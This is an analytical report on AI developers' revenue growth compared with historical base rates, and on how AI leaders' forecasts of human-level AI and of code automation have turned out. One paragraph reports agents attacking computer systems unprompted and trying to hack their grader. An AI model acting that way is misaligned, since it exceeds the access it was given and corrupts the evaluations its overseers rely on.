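Some of the growth behind these averages was very uneven. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth came in the last two years, when its revenue more than doubled each year from a base of about $28 billion. Epoch found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a year from above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies levelled off and fell over the next two years. Neither is a close match for an AI company, since Gilead's patients no longer needed the drug once it cured them, and Cheniere had no control over gas prices.

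Epoch's search could have missed a company because its researcher had no complete database of company revenue. He mostly asked AI models for examples, checked some of the answers by hand, and invited readers to send in faster cases. The list of seven also includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so it doesn't show how many got to $10 billion and then stalled.

### Five-year growth at large US companies

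Mauboussin and Callahan, who work for Morgan Stanley's investment arm, collected every five-year period from 1950 to 2024 in which a US public company started with inflation-adjusted sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, including companies that stalled (*Bayes and Base Rates*, 2026). Sales grew by an average of 7% a year across the 18,897 periods, which came from 2,229 companies. OpenAI was then projecting that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, which requires growth of 108% a year. No company in the sample had grown that fast. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) reports that America Online came closest, at 103%, by merging with Time Warner, which had more than five times its sales.

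The two analysts calculated that growth of 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Such growth would be practically impossible if growth rates followed a normal distribution, but the analysts point out that the rates don't. About one company in a thousand grew by 55-60% a year, while a normal distribution would produce practically none.

The probability of an event that has never happened should still be set above zero, because otherwise no evidence could raise it. Two common rules of thumb for estimating it are 3/N and 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of past cases. With 18,897 cases, they give about 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 18,900. These estimates are probably too low because the periods overlap. For example, a company's growth from 2001 to 2006 mostly overlaps with its growth from 2002 to 2007. Counting each company once gives about 1 in 740 and 1 in 2,200, which are still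 very low probabilities.

Some readers wanted a comparison with software companies only. Mauboussin and Callahan replied that this resembles the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific scenario is more likely than a general one, since no part of the sample can contain a faster company than the whole. That is true of the fastest growth on record, but very fast growth could still be more common among software companies even if none of them holds the record. Their growth was a little lower on average, at 5.4% a year, but varied more. The sample has only 350 periods for software, which is too few to show how common extreme growth is there.

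The sample also leaves out private companies, such as Uber in its fastest years. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was until November.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and will be about $53.5 billion in 2026 if its run rate holds at October's level. It therefore passed Epoch's first test, growth from under $1 billion to over $10 billion, in two years instead of three.

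Anthropic also grew faster than any company of its size that Epoch had found. Epoch's $100 billion comparison starts when a company has yearly revenue of $9 billion to $13 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months rose from about $9 billion at the end of March 2026 to $35.3 billion at the end of September, nearly quadrupling in six months. Gilead's revenue grew by a factor of 2.3 in a full year. OpenAI will probably outgrow Gilead too, with revenue rising from $13 billion to about $35 billion.

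A year like this makes OpenAI's older projections much easier to reach. The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI earns $35 billion in 2026.

| OpenAI's projection | Yearly growth it originally required | Yearly growth still required after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in 2028 | 97% from 2025 | 69% |
| $145 billion in 2029 | 108% from 2024 | 61% |
| $200 billion in 2030 | 73% from 2025 | 55% |
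| $350 billion in 2030 (made in July 2026) | 93% from 2025 | 78% |

The first of these now has a precedent, because Nvidia grew more than 69% a year for two years from a similar base. But OpenAI has since raised its projections, and the newest one requires growth of 78% a year for four years. Anthropic's 2028 projection is harder to match with a past case than OpenAI's. Nvidia's second doubling started from just over $56 billion, about where Anthropic will finish 2026, and Anthropic would need almost two such doublings in a row.

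### What does one exception change?

One more fast-growing company hardly changes the base rate for companies in general. Before 2026, none of Mauboussin and Callahan's 2,229 companies had grown as fast as OpenAI projected, and adding one that did would make the rate one in 2,230. But Anthropic's growth shows that a company this large can grow this fast, and it gives reason to doubt that ordinary companies are the right comparison for AI developers.

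Not all AI developers grow like this. Epoch's You and Bye (2026) noted in *An update on AI’s most important number* that every company dedicated to building AI models other than Anthropic and OpenAI had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported, including Mistral, the Chinese laboratories and xAI before SpaceX bought it. People discuss Anthropic and OpenAI because they are the two that succeeded. Both also depend on the same boom, so they are not really independent pieces of evidence.

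Mauboussin and Callahan's periods also last five years, and Anthropic's exceptional year covers only one of them. If its revenue stayed at $53.5 billion until 2030, its growth would still have averaged 63% a year since 2025, which very few companies in their sample managed. To match America Online's record without a merger, Anthropic would need revenue of $158 billion in 2030, or growth of 31% a year from now on. That revenue would be about a quarter of the $600 billion Goldman expects, so Anthropic could become the fastest-growing large company in 75 years and still badly disappoint its shareholders.

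Tesla is a similar case on a smaller scale. Musk projected that its revenue would grow by 50% a year, and an article from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, called this salesmanship. Mauboussin had found only six companies of similar size that grew 30-35% a year for that long. By Epoch's count, Tesla went on to grow about 39% a year for seven years. Tesla seems to have grown more slowly than Musk projected but faster than those six companies, though the periods may not match exactly.

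### Does fast growth last?

You and Bye added the two companies' run rates together so that customers who move from one to the other don't count as growth. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. It has since grown to about $131 billion, a pace of roughly 2.4 times a year. These totals mix two accounting methods and somewhat different dates, so the slowdown is approximate.

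They suggested that the surge may have happened because coding agents, AI programs that write software with little help, became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. If this explanation is right, growth will keep slowing unless AI becomes good enough at another large class of work. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

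*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) is the best-known study of whether fast growth continues. It covers US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year, and counts how many grew faster than the median company several years in a row. If each year's result were a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would beat the median five years in a row.

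| Faster than the median | Expected by luck | Sales | Net income before one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years in a row | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Ten years in a row | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Three more years, after three such years | 12.5% | 22.8% | 12.5% |

Sales growth persists to some extent. But more than three quarters of the companies with above-median sales growth for three years failed to stay above the median for the next three, and the median was only about 10% a year. Profit growth barely persisted at all. The study explains that a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or entering new markets, which reduces its margins, and that competition erodes unusually high profits. Even these results look slightly better than they should, because they leave out companies that disappeared.

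Past sales growth is some evidence that sales will keep growing, but Chan and colleagues found that past profit growth barely helped predict future profits. This is a bigger problem for AI companies' valuations than for their revenue projections, because the valuations also depend on profits. PitchBook's calculation, for example, required Anthropic to turn about a third of its revenue into free cash flow in 2030.

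### How accurate are young companies' projections?

Companies that go public through an ordinary share sale rarely publish projections, so researchers have studied companies that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed shell that raises money and then merges with a private business. About 80% of the businesses that went public this way published projections.

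*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* covered SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021. Only 35% of the companies whose later revenue was known met or beat their projections, and the share was lower for longer-range projections. The average projection extended almost four years ahead, according to a 2022 summary of the paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Projected growth was about three times the actual growth of similar companies.

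The people behind these deals had strong reasons to exaggerate. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), which drew on 142 mergers, explained that the SPAC's sponsors got paid only if the merger went through, and that the private business could get a higher price by projecting more revenue. Individual investors seem to have believed the figures. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* found that higher projected growth came with more trading by individuals and a rise in the share price when the merger was announced. Companies that projected higher growth later tended to do worse, both as businesses and as investments, and to face more lawsuits.

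Like the companies that merged with SPACs, OpenAI and Anthropic get a better price for their shares if investors believe their revenue will be high, but they are far stronger businesses than most of those companies. They have met or beaten most of their yearly revenue projections so far. Most of those projections covered only the next year or so, though. The projections for 2028 to 2030 are longer-term, and long-term projections did worst in the SPAC mergers.

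### The limit set by the world economy

Whatever the precedents, Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long, since it would go from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $100 trillion at the end of 2029. The world economy produced $117.2 trillion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*.

Revenue of R that grows by a factor of g each year reaches world output W after ln(W / R) / ln(g) years. The table starts from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion and holds world output at its 2025 level.

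| Growth factor per year | Years until revenue equals world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 |
| 1.84 (Goldman's forecast) | 11.9 |
| 1.3 (median of Epoch's seven companies) | 27.7 |

You and Bye did the same calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI together and got about six years at threefold growth. They used this result to argue that within six years, either the growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy. They did not consider the result itself a reasonable forecast.

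Growth must slow by the date this limit implies, but it could slow long before then. The limit doesn't count against the projections that investors actually use, such as Goldman's $600 billion for 2030, which is about 0.5% of world output.

### How much could customers pay?

A more useful limit is the value of the work that AI can help with. In its October 2025 article, Epoch made a rough estimate of what AI companies could earn from the products of that time and the near future:

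1. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year.
2. People could do about 20% of that work remotely, which makes $22 trillion. (Epoch had put the share at a third in the US and assumed that it is lower elsewhere.)
3. If AI makes this work 10% more productive, it adds $2.2 trillion of value.
4. If AI companies collect a tenth of the added value, they earn $220 billion.

Epoch called its figures for the productivity gain and the captured share speculative. Estimates of the gain vary widely, and some are negative. Because the estimate multiplies these figures, a gain of 5% with the same share captured would give only $110 billion. Anthropic's prospectus starts from a larger base, valuing the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion, according to PYMNTS. With Epoch's other assumptions, that base gives $400 billion.

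Less than a year later, the industry had almost reached Epoch's figure. You and Bye cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. This doesn't confirm that AI has made remote work 10% more productive, since businesses may be paying for tools they are still trying out.

OpenAI's projection for itself and Goldman's forecast for Anthropic add up to about $950 billion in 2030, far more than $220 billion, and that excludes Google and every other company. If AI companies still collected a tenth of the value they added, AI would have to make remote-capable work 43% more productive to reach that total, or 24% using Anthropic's $40 trillion base. The companies could also collect a larger share, but competition between them makes that harder. Epoch expects the market to eventually become much larger than $220 billion, but in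 2025 it questioned how much of that market AI companies could reach in three years.

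## How often have AI leaders said that human-level AI is a few years away?

Combined revenue of $950 billion in 2030 would be much easier to reach if AI could do most of the work that people do at a computer. The leaders of the AI companies have said since 2023 that such AI could be a few years away. Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic, predicted when it would arrive at least eight times between August 2023 and June 2026, and their predicted date slipped by about a year over the last twenty months. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has predicted 2028 since 2011, and Elon Musk predicted 2025.

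### Amodei's eight forecasts

In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly at human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a machine that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away, but such a machine might still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Press coverage shortened this to "human-level" AI in two to three years.

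In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI, a much harder target than his previous one, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Around the same time he also named 2026-2027, according to Lockwood's personal list of such claims. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* reported that in January 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that AI models would gradually become better than people at almost everything within two or three years. A month later he said the "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

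Anthropic then published two versions of the forecast. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay. The essay had given 2026 only as an early possibility.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "as I wrote in" his earlier essay. That is a fair summary of the wait the earlier essay gave when it came out, but repeating it fifteen months later moves the predicted date back by fifteen months, even though Amodei presented his view as unchanged.

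Amodei gave Patel his most precise forecast the next month. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" at about 50% within one to three years, and within ten years at 90% early in the interview and 95% to 99% later. His latest forecast with a timeframe is from June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more compute) held for another year or two.

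| Date | What would arrive | Words used | Stated confidence | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | "two or three years" | "could happen" | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | "as early as 2026" | "could" | 2026 or later |
| January 2025 | AI better than people at almost everything | "over the next two or three years" | "relatively confident" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
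| February 2025 | "Country of geniuses" | "by 2026 or 2027" | "possibly"; "almost certainly" by 2030 | 2026 to 2027 |
| March 2025 (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | "late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years away" | "a decent chance" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | about 50% | February 2027 to February 2029 |
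| June 2026 | Powerful AI | "only a year or two longer" | "likely", if scaling laws hold | June 2027 to June 2028 |

### Is Amodei's forecast receding?

A simple test for a receding forecast is to plot each implied date against the date of the statement and measure the slope. Someone who says "two years away" in 2023, 2024 and 2025 implies 2025, 2026 and 2027, so the slope is 1 and the wait never gets shorter. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the date slips by less than the time that has passed, so the wait shrinks slowly. Saying "2028" every time gives a slope of 0. A slope below 0 means the predicted date is getting earlier, for example moving from 2030 to 2029.

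Amodei said "two or three years" in both August 2023 and January 2025, but the first statement was about AI holding a conversation and the second was about AI being better than people at almost everything. Critics who treat them as the same forecast can easily conclude that his predicted date moves back a year every year, a slope of exactly 1.

The following table shows the slopes of three straight lines fitted to his statements. He usually gave a range, so there is one line for the early end, one for the midpoint and one for the late end. For October 2024 and February 2025, the range runs from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

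| Statements included | Early end | Midpoint | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, treated as the same target | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Only the six about powerful AI or the "country of geniuses" | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Those six, plus "within a few years" from August 2023 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The last row uses another remark from the 2023 interview. Amodei listed several harder thresholds, including AI that takes over research from people and AI that is as productive as the average person. He suspected that all of them would come "within a few years". If "a few" means three to five, he was already expecting something close to powerful AI between 2026 and 2028, and his forecast has barely moved since. But these thresholds are easier than powerful AI, so the last row probably makes his forecasts look somewhat more consistent than they were.

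The second row is the fairest because all six statements have nearly the same target. At a slope of 0.71, the predicted date moves eight or nine months later each year, so the wait shortens by only three or four months. At that rate, a two-year wait would take almost seven years to end. Six statements in twenty months are too few to show that the pattern will continue, and one interview can change the result. When Patel reminded Amodei of Anthropic's official date in February 2026, Amodei repeated his hunch of "2026, maybe 2027". If that counts as his forecast for the month, his date had not moved since October 2024. If "one to three years" counts instead, the midpoint had moved about thirteen months later over sixteen months, a slope of roughly 0.8.

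A forecaster can also have honest reasons to keep moving a predicted date back. If an event is equally likely to happen in any year, the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited, as in some earthquake models. Amodei's February 2026 numbers happen to fit this pattern, since a constant 21% chance each year gives a 50% chance within three years and a 90% chance within ten. If human-level AI had not arrived a year later, he could repeat the same numbers without contradicting himself.

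However, Amodei argues that AI is improving along a smooth curve, not that powerful AI could come at any moment. He told Patel that the curve had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Someone extrapolating a smooth curve should be able to keep the same date unless the curve bends or the target changes. His midpoint has slipped from about the start of 2027 to about the start of 2028. That is within the year or two of error he allowed, but a second slip of the same size would use up most of it.

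### What the other leaders have said

Legg is the clearest example of a fixed forecast. At the end of 2011, more than ten years before ChatGPT, he wrote that he was keeping his prediction for human-level AGI, a probability distribution with a mean of 2028. In late 2023 he said there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The table compares his forecasts with those of the other leaders.

| Date | Speaker | What would arrive | Forecast | Implied date |
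|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | Legg | Human-level AGI | Mean of 2028 | 2028 |
| 2020 | Musk | AI "vastly smarter" than people | Within five years | 2025 |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence | Possible within ten years | 2033 |
| Late 2023 | Legg | AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | 2028 |
| Late 2023 | Altman | AGI | Possible in four or five years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably next year, or within two years | 2025 to April 2026 |
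| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis | AGI | "As soon as 10 years" | 2034 |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | During Donald Trump's term | By January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 50% chance by the end of the decade | 2030 |

Demis Hassabis seemed to shorten his forecast for human-level AI in the winter of 2024-25, from "as soon as" ten years to "probably" three to five. The change was even larger than it looks, because the first forecast gave the earliest date he thought possible and the second gave the date he expected. But in March 2025 he lengthened his forecast to five to ten years, which matches the range of 2030 to 2035 that Lockwood lists for him, and in January 2026 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030.

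The slope test doesn't work well for Hassabis. His date moved about five years closer between autumn 2024 and January 2025, then more than three years further away by March. AI itself did not change enough that winter to explain both shifts. He probably phrased the same broad uncertainty differently for different interviewers, so a journalist who quoted only one of these remarks could make him sound either cautious or excited. His forecast for 2030 is a better guide to his view because it includes a probability.

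Sam Altman's forecasts are vague but fairly steady. In late 2023 he thought AGI could arrive in four or five years, so by the end of 2028 at the latest. Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during the new administration, which is almost the same deadline, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. Altman also wrote that month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date and didn't say what the traditional understanding was. OpenAI's ten-year forecast from 2023 was for superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in every area, so it doesn't conflict with Altman's shorter forecast for AGI.

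Musk's two forecasts also have a slope of about 0. In both 2020 and 2024 he gave 2025 as the date, according to Keenable's anonymous list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, and he was wrong. Keeping the same date makes a forecast easier to check, but no more likely to be right.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has predicted that AI will automate all white-collar work within 18 months, according to a Fortune headline. That is a prediction about jobs, not necessarily about AGI, however defined.

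Axios argued in early 2025 that "a few years" suits the industry because it is close enough to excite people but far enough away that they will forget the promise before it falls due, so leaders can make it again. This describes Amodei's January 2026 essay quite well, but not Legg, who has named the same year for well over a decade, or Altman, whose deadline hardly moved between 2023 and 2025. The leaders' dates have also come closer together. The midpoint of Amodei's latest forecast is now about the start of 2028, which nearly matches Legg's date.

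### Which forecasts have come due?

Most of these forecasts are still open. Only Amodei's first forecast and Musk's two have passed their last possible date.

Amodei's forecast from August 2023 came true. In February 2026, halfway through the period he had given, Patel told him he had been right. There was no formal test, and Patel is a friendly judge, but few people would now dispute that an AI model can keep up an educated conversation for an hour. Patel was still disappointed, because he had assumed that such a model could automate large parts of office work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that this might not follow, because a company needs AI that is better than its specialists, and fitting a chatbot into the way people work takes time.

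Musk's forecasts for 2025 failed. In February 2026, Amodei said that nobody had a "country of geniuses" and that everyone in Washington would know if somebody did. He also rejected the idea that AI was basically at AGI already and only had to spread. Amodei had no obvious reason to play down AI's abilities, and the AI he described was similar to what Musk had forecast. Musk's "within two years" allows two more months, but they don't change the result.

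Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, which is compatible with any date from 2026 onwards. Anthropic's prediction of "late 2026 or early 2027" is much more useful because it gives a period of about six months, of which about four remain, and describes what should exist by then.

### Does powerful AI exist yet?

In March 2025, Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI that are slightly easier to meet than the definition in Amodei's essay. Anthropic required AI to match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's intellect, rather than be smarter than one as the essay did. It also left writing out of its list of fields and omitted the essay's requirements that AI use a computer more skilfully than the most capable people and that millions of copies run at high speed.

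The first property is intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has clearly reached it in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

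Another of the essay's examples was writing extremely good novels. No computer can check a novel, or most decisions about which biology experiment to run or which product to build. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Amodei had the same doubt in February. The first property is only partly met, because Anthropic's wording requires *most* disciplines and a computer can check the answers in only a minority of them.

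The second property is the ability to use every interface available to someone working at a computer. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that AI models still weren't reliable enough at this, which was holding back their use. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. They could clearly operate a mouse, keyboard and browser, which is how Anthropic's text describes the property. If "all interfaces" means AI can handle any program as dependably as an office worker, a score of 70% was not enough, but the models have had most of a year to improve since then.

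The third property is the ability to work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can complete a very long piece of reasoning. But Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude did not do the whole task alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident shows that AI agents can work autonomously, but it is evidence against their working as a capable employee would, because such an employee would have asked first.

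The fourth property is controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. It is the hardest to score, because Anthropic did not say how well the AI must do this. If sending commands is enough, AI can already do it, since software has sent commands to laboratory robots for decades. Under a stricter standard, AI would have to run a laboratory's experiments about as well as its scientists do.

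Current AI partly matches the four properties. An AI model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is far beyond what most people expected when Anthropic published its forecast. But one result in mathematics doesn't show that AI has reached the same level in most disciplines, and Amodei himself does not write as if it has already crossed the threshold. In September he hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two before AI models reached "critical levels of capability". In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain", which suggests that some domains are left.

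### A stricter test of the same forecast

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make Anthropic's forecast easier to check in November 2025. It reasoned that powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, should be able to do three things:

1. Carry out practically all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. Do practically all of the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
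3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

There might not be enough compute to automate all of this work at once, so the test is whether AI could do any given part of it. Redwood proposed calling the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This standard is generous to Anthropic because it adds three months to the deadline and a single success would keep the forecast from being clearly false.

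AI does not seem to have passed the first test yet. In September, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer. But this process was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, which suggests that this had not happened yet.

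Redwood also worked out which milestones to expect if Anthropic was right, because Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions. In this timeline, AI makes research engineers about five times as productive by September 2026 and can do practically all of their work by December. Full automation of AI research follows in February 2027 and powerful AI in March. Amodei's September essay describes AI that was starting to build its successors, so progress is probably behind this schedule, but not by many years.

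Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It based this mainly on the steady growth in the length of software tasks AI could complete, which pointed to a later date. It thought only an unusual breakthrough was likely to bring powerful AI so soon. It still thought powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Anthropic never gave a probability that powerful AI would arrive in time, and its wording ranged from "could" to "we expect", so Redwood assumed 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result would favour Redwood's forecast by a factor of about 1.9 (94/50), which is weak evidence. If it does, the result would favour Anthropic's by a factor of about 8 (50/6). Redwood warned against reading too much into a single miss, but it wanted Anthropic to admit one and adjust its views.

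A miss could also be partly deliberate. When Amodei made his first forecast in 2023, he said the main thing that could delay what he predicted was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. In September 2026 he called for companies to do that. If they slow down enough to delay powerful AI beyond March 2027, the missed deadline will be weaker evidence of how well he understood the technology. It would still be a miss, because Anthropic's published forecast did not include that condition.

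### Who keeps track of these forecasts?

Nobody seems to keep a complete record of what AI leaders have predicted and how it turned out. The existing lists are small, and the most detailed one, by Keenable, includes only predictions that missed their deadlines. It contains 44 predictions by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025, whose deadlines had passed by August 28, 2026. Musk has six entries, and Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg have two each.

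A list like this can't give a success rate. Musk's six misses could be his whole record, or he could have made twenty predictions and got fourteen right. Amodei's two entries are both missed deadlines for AI that writes code, and his successful forecast from 2023 isn't on the list, so anyone who judged him by the list alone would think he had never been right.

Overly optimistic predictions are also more likely to make the list than overly pessimistic ones. Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic, including Hubert Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess in the 1960s. A 2025 prediction that AGI will arrive by 2027 can be proven wrong within two years, while a prediction that it won't arrive before 2060 usually has no earlier deadline to miss. The list includes only predictions that a later article assessed, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous person's failed promise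 than about a forecast that came true.

Some entries weren't firm predictions, and Keenable marks several as uncertain. Altman had said that something "might" happen, and Zuckerberg had announced goals. Legg gave probabilities. The list counts an early date of his as a miss, but he had only called that date plausible, so its passing doesn't show that he was wrong. His actual forecast was a 50% chance by 2028, which is still two years away.

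Lockwood includes people with longer timelines, such as the head of the Chinese company Baidu, who thought AGI was more than ten years away. But he doesn't score the predictions, and he sometimes groups different kinds of AI under one term. He lists Amodei as expecting "superintelligence" as early as 2026, although Amodei's essay uses the term "powerful AI" and describes it in detail. OpenAI used "superintelligence" for something it thought might take until 2033. The shared word makes the two predictions look seven years apart, but much of that gap may come from the definitions.

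Redwood's analysis is the most careful of the three. Redwood quotes the definition, turns it into tests, sets a final date and states its own probability in advance, so readers can score both Redwood and Anthropic. But the analysis covers only one forecast, and Redwood needed a long article to work out what Anthropic meant. A similar record covering every leader would have to include the forecasts that came true, and someone would have to agree on the definitions with the forecasters before the deadlines passed.

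## Have the leaders' more specific predictions come true?

AI leaders have also made narrower predictions with deadlines, such as when AI would write most code or do the work of a research intern. These are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI. Five of the predictions in the table have come due, and two came true on time. The other three did not come true by their deadlines, although two of those later came true inside the AI companies.

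| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman | AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Late |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, missed for all software |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| 2025 | Kevin Scott, Microsoft | AI writes 95% of code | 2030 | Pending, ahead of schedule |
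| May 2025 | Amodei | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Pending |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | AI agents need another decade to work properly | 2035 | Pending, already too cautious for programming |
| October 2025 | Altman | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met |
| October 2025 | Altman | A full automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pending |
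| January 2026 | Amodei | AI handles most software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Pending |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | AI matches people at most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | Pending |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a skilled person days | End of 2026 | Met |

Like Keenable's list, this sample of well-known predictions can't be used to estimate a success rate, since journalists and researchers tend to quote and check bold claims. Several of the predictions also depend on AI getting better at programming. If that progress had stopped in 2025, nearly all of them would have failed.

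Leaders themselves tend to remember the predictions that came true. In March 2025, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years. Both happened, but he may have forgotten predictions from that time that failed.

### Would AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction at the same event, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank. Asked how AI would affect jobs, he said that AI was making the most progress in programming, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would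 still have to specify what a program should do, choose its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as 90% of all code produced. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which suggests he was thinking of Anthropic, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. The most natural reading is therefore professional software in general, though a more generous one is Anthropic's own code.

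By September 2025, when the six months ended, the prediction had clearly failed for software in general. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20-25% of the code that companies put into use. The founder of one startup said he wouldn't be surprised if AI at least drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see.

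Amodei maintained that he had been right about Anthropic. That September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range too wide to show whether he was right. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

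Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined these remarks that autumn, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, such as single-use scripts, but people don't usually count those when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

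Redwood also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. It interpreted "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Redwood thought its own forecast would have scored a little over one bit better than his. One bit means giving twice the probability to what actually happened, so Redwood must have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%. That is a modest advantage, and Redwood was more worried that Amodei wouldn't admit the miss.

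### When did Anthropic reach 90%?

Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its prospectus, filed in October 2026, put Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

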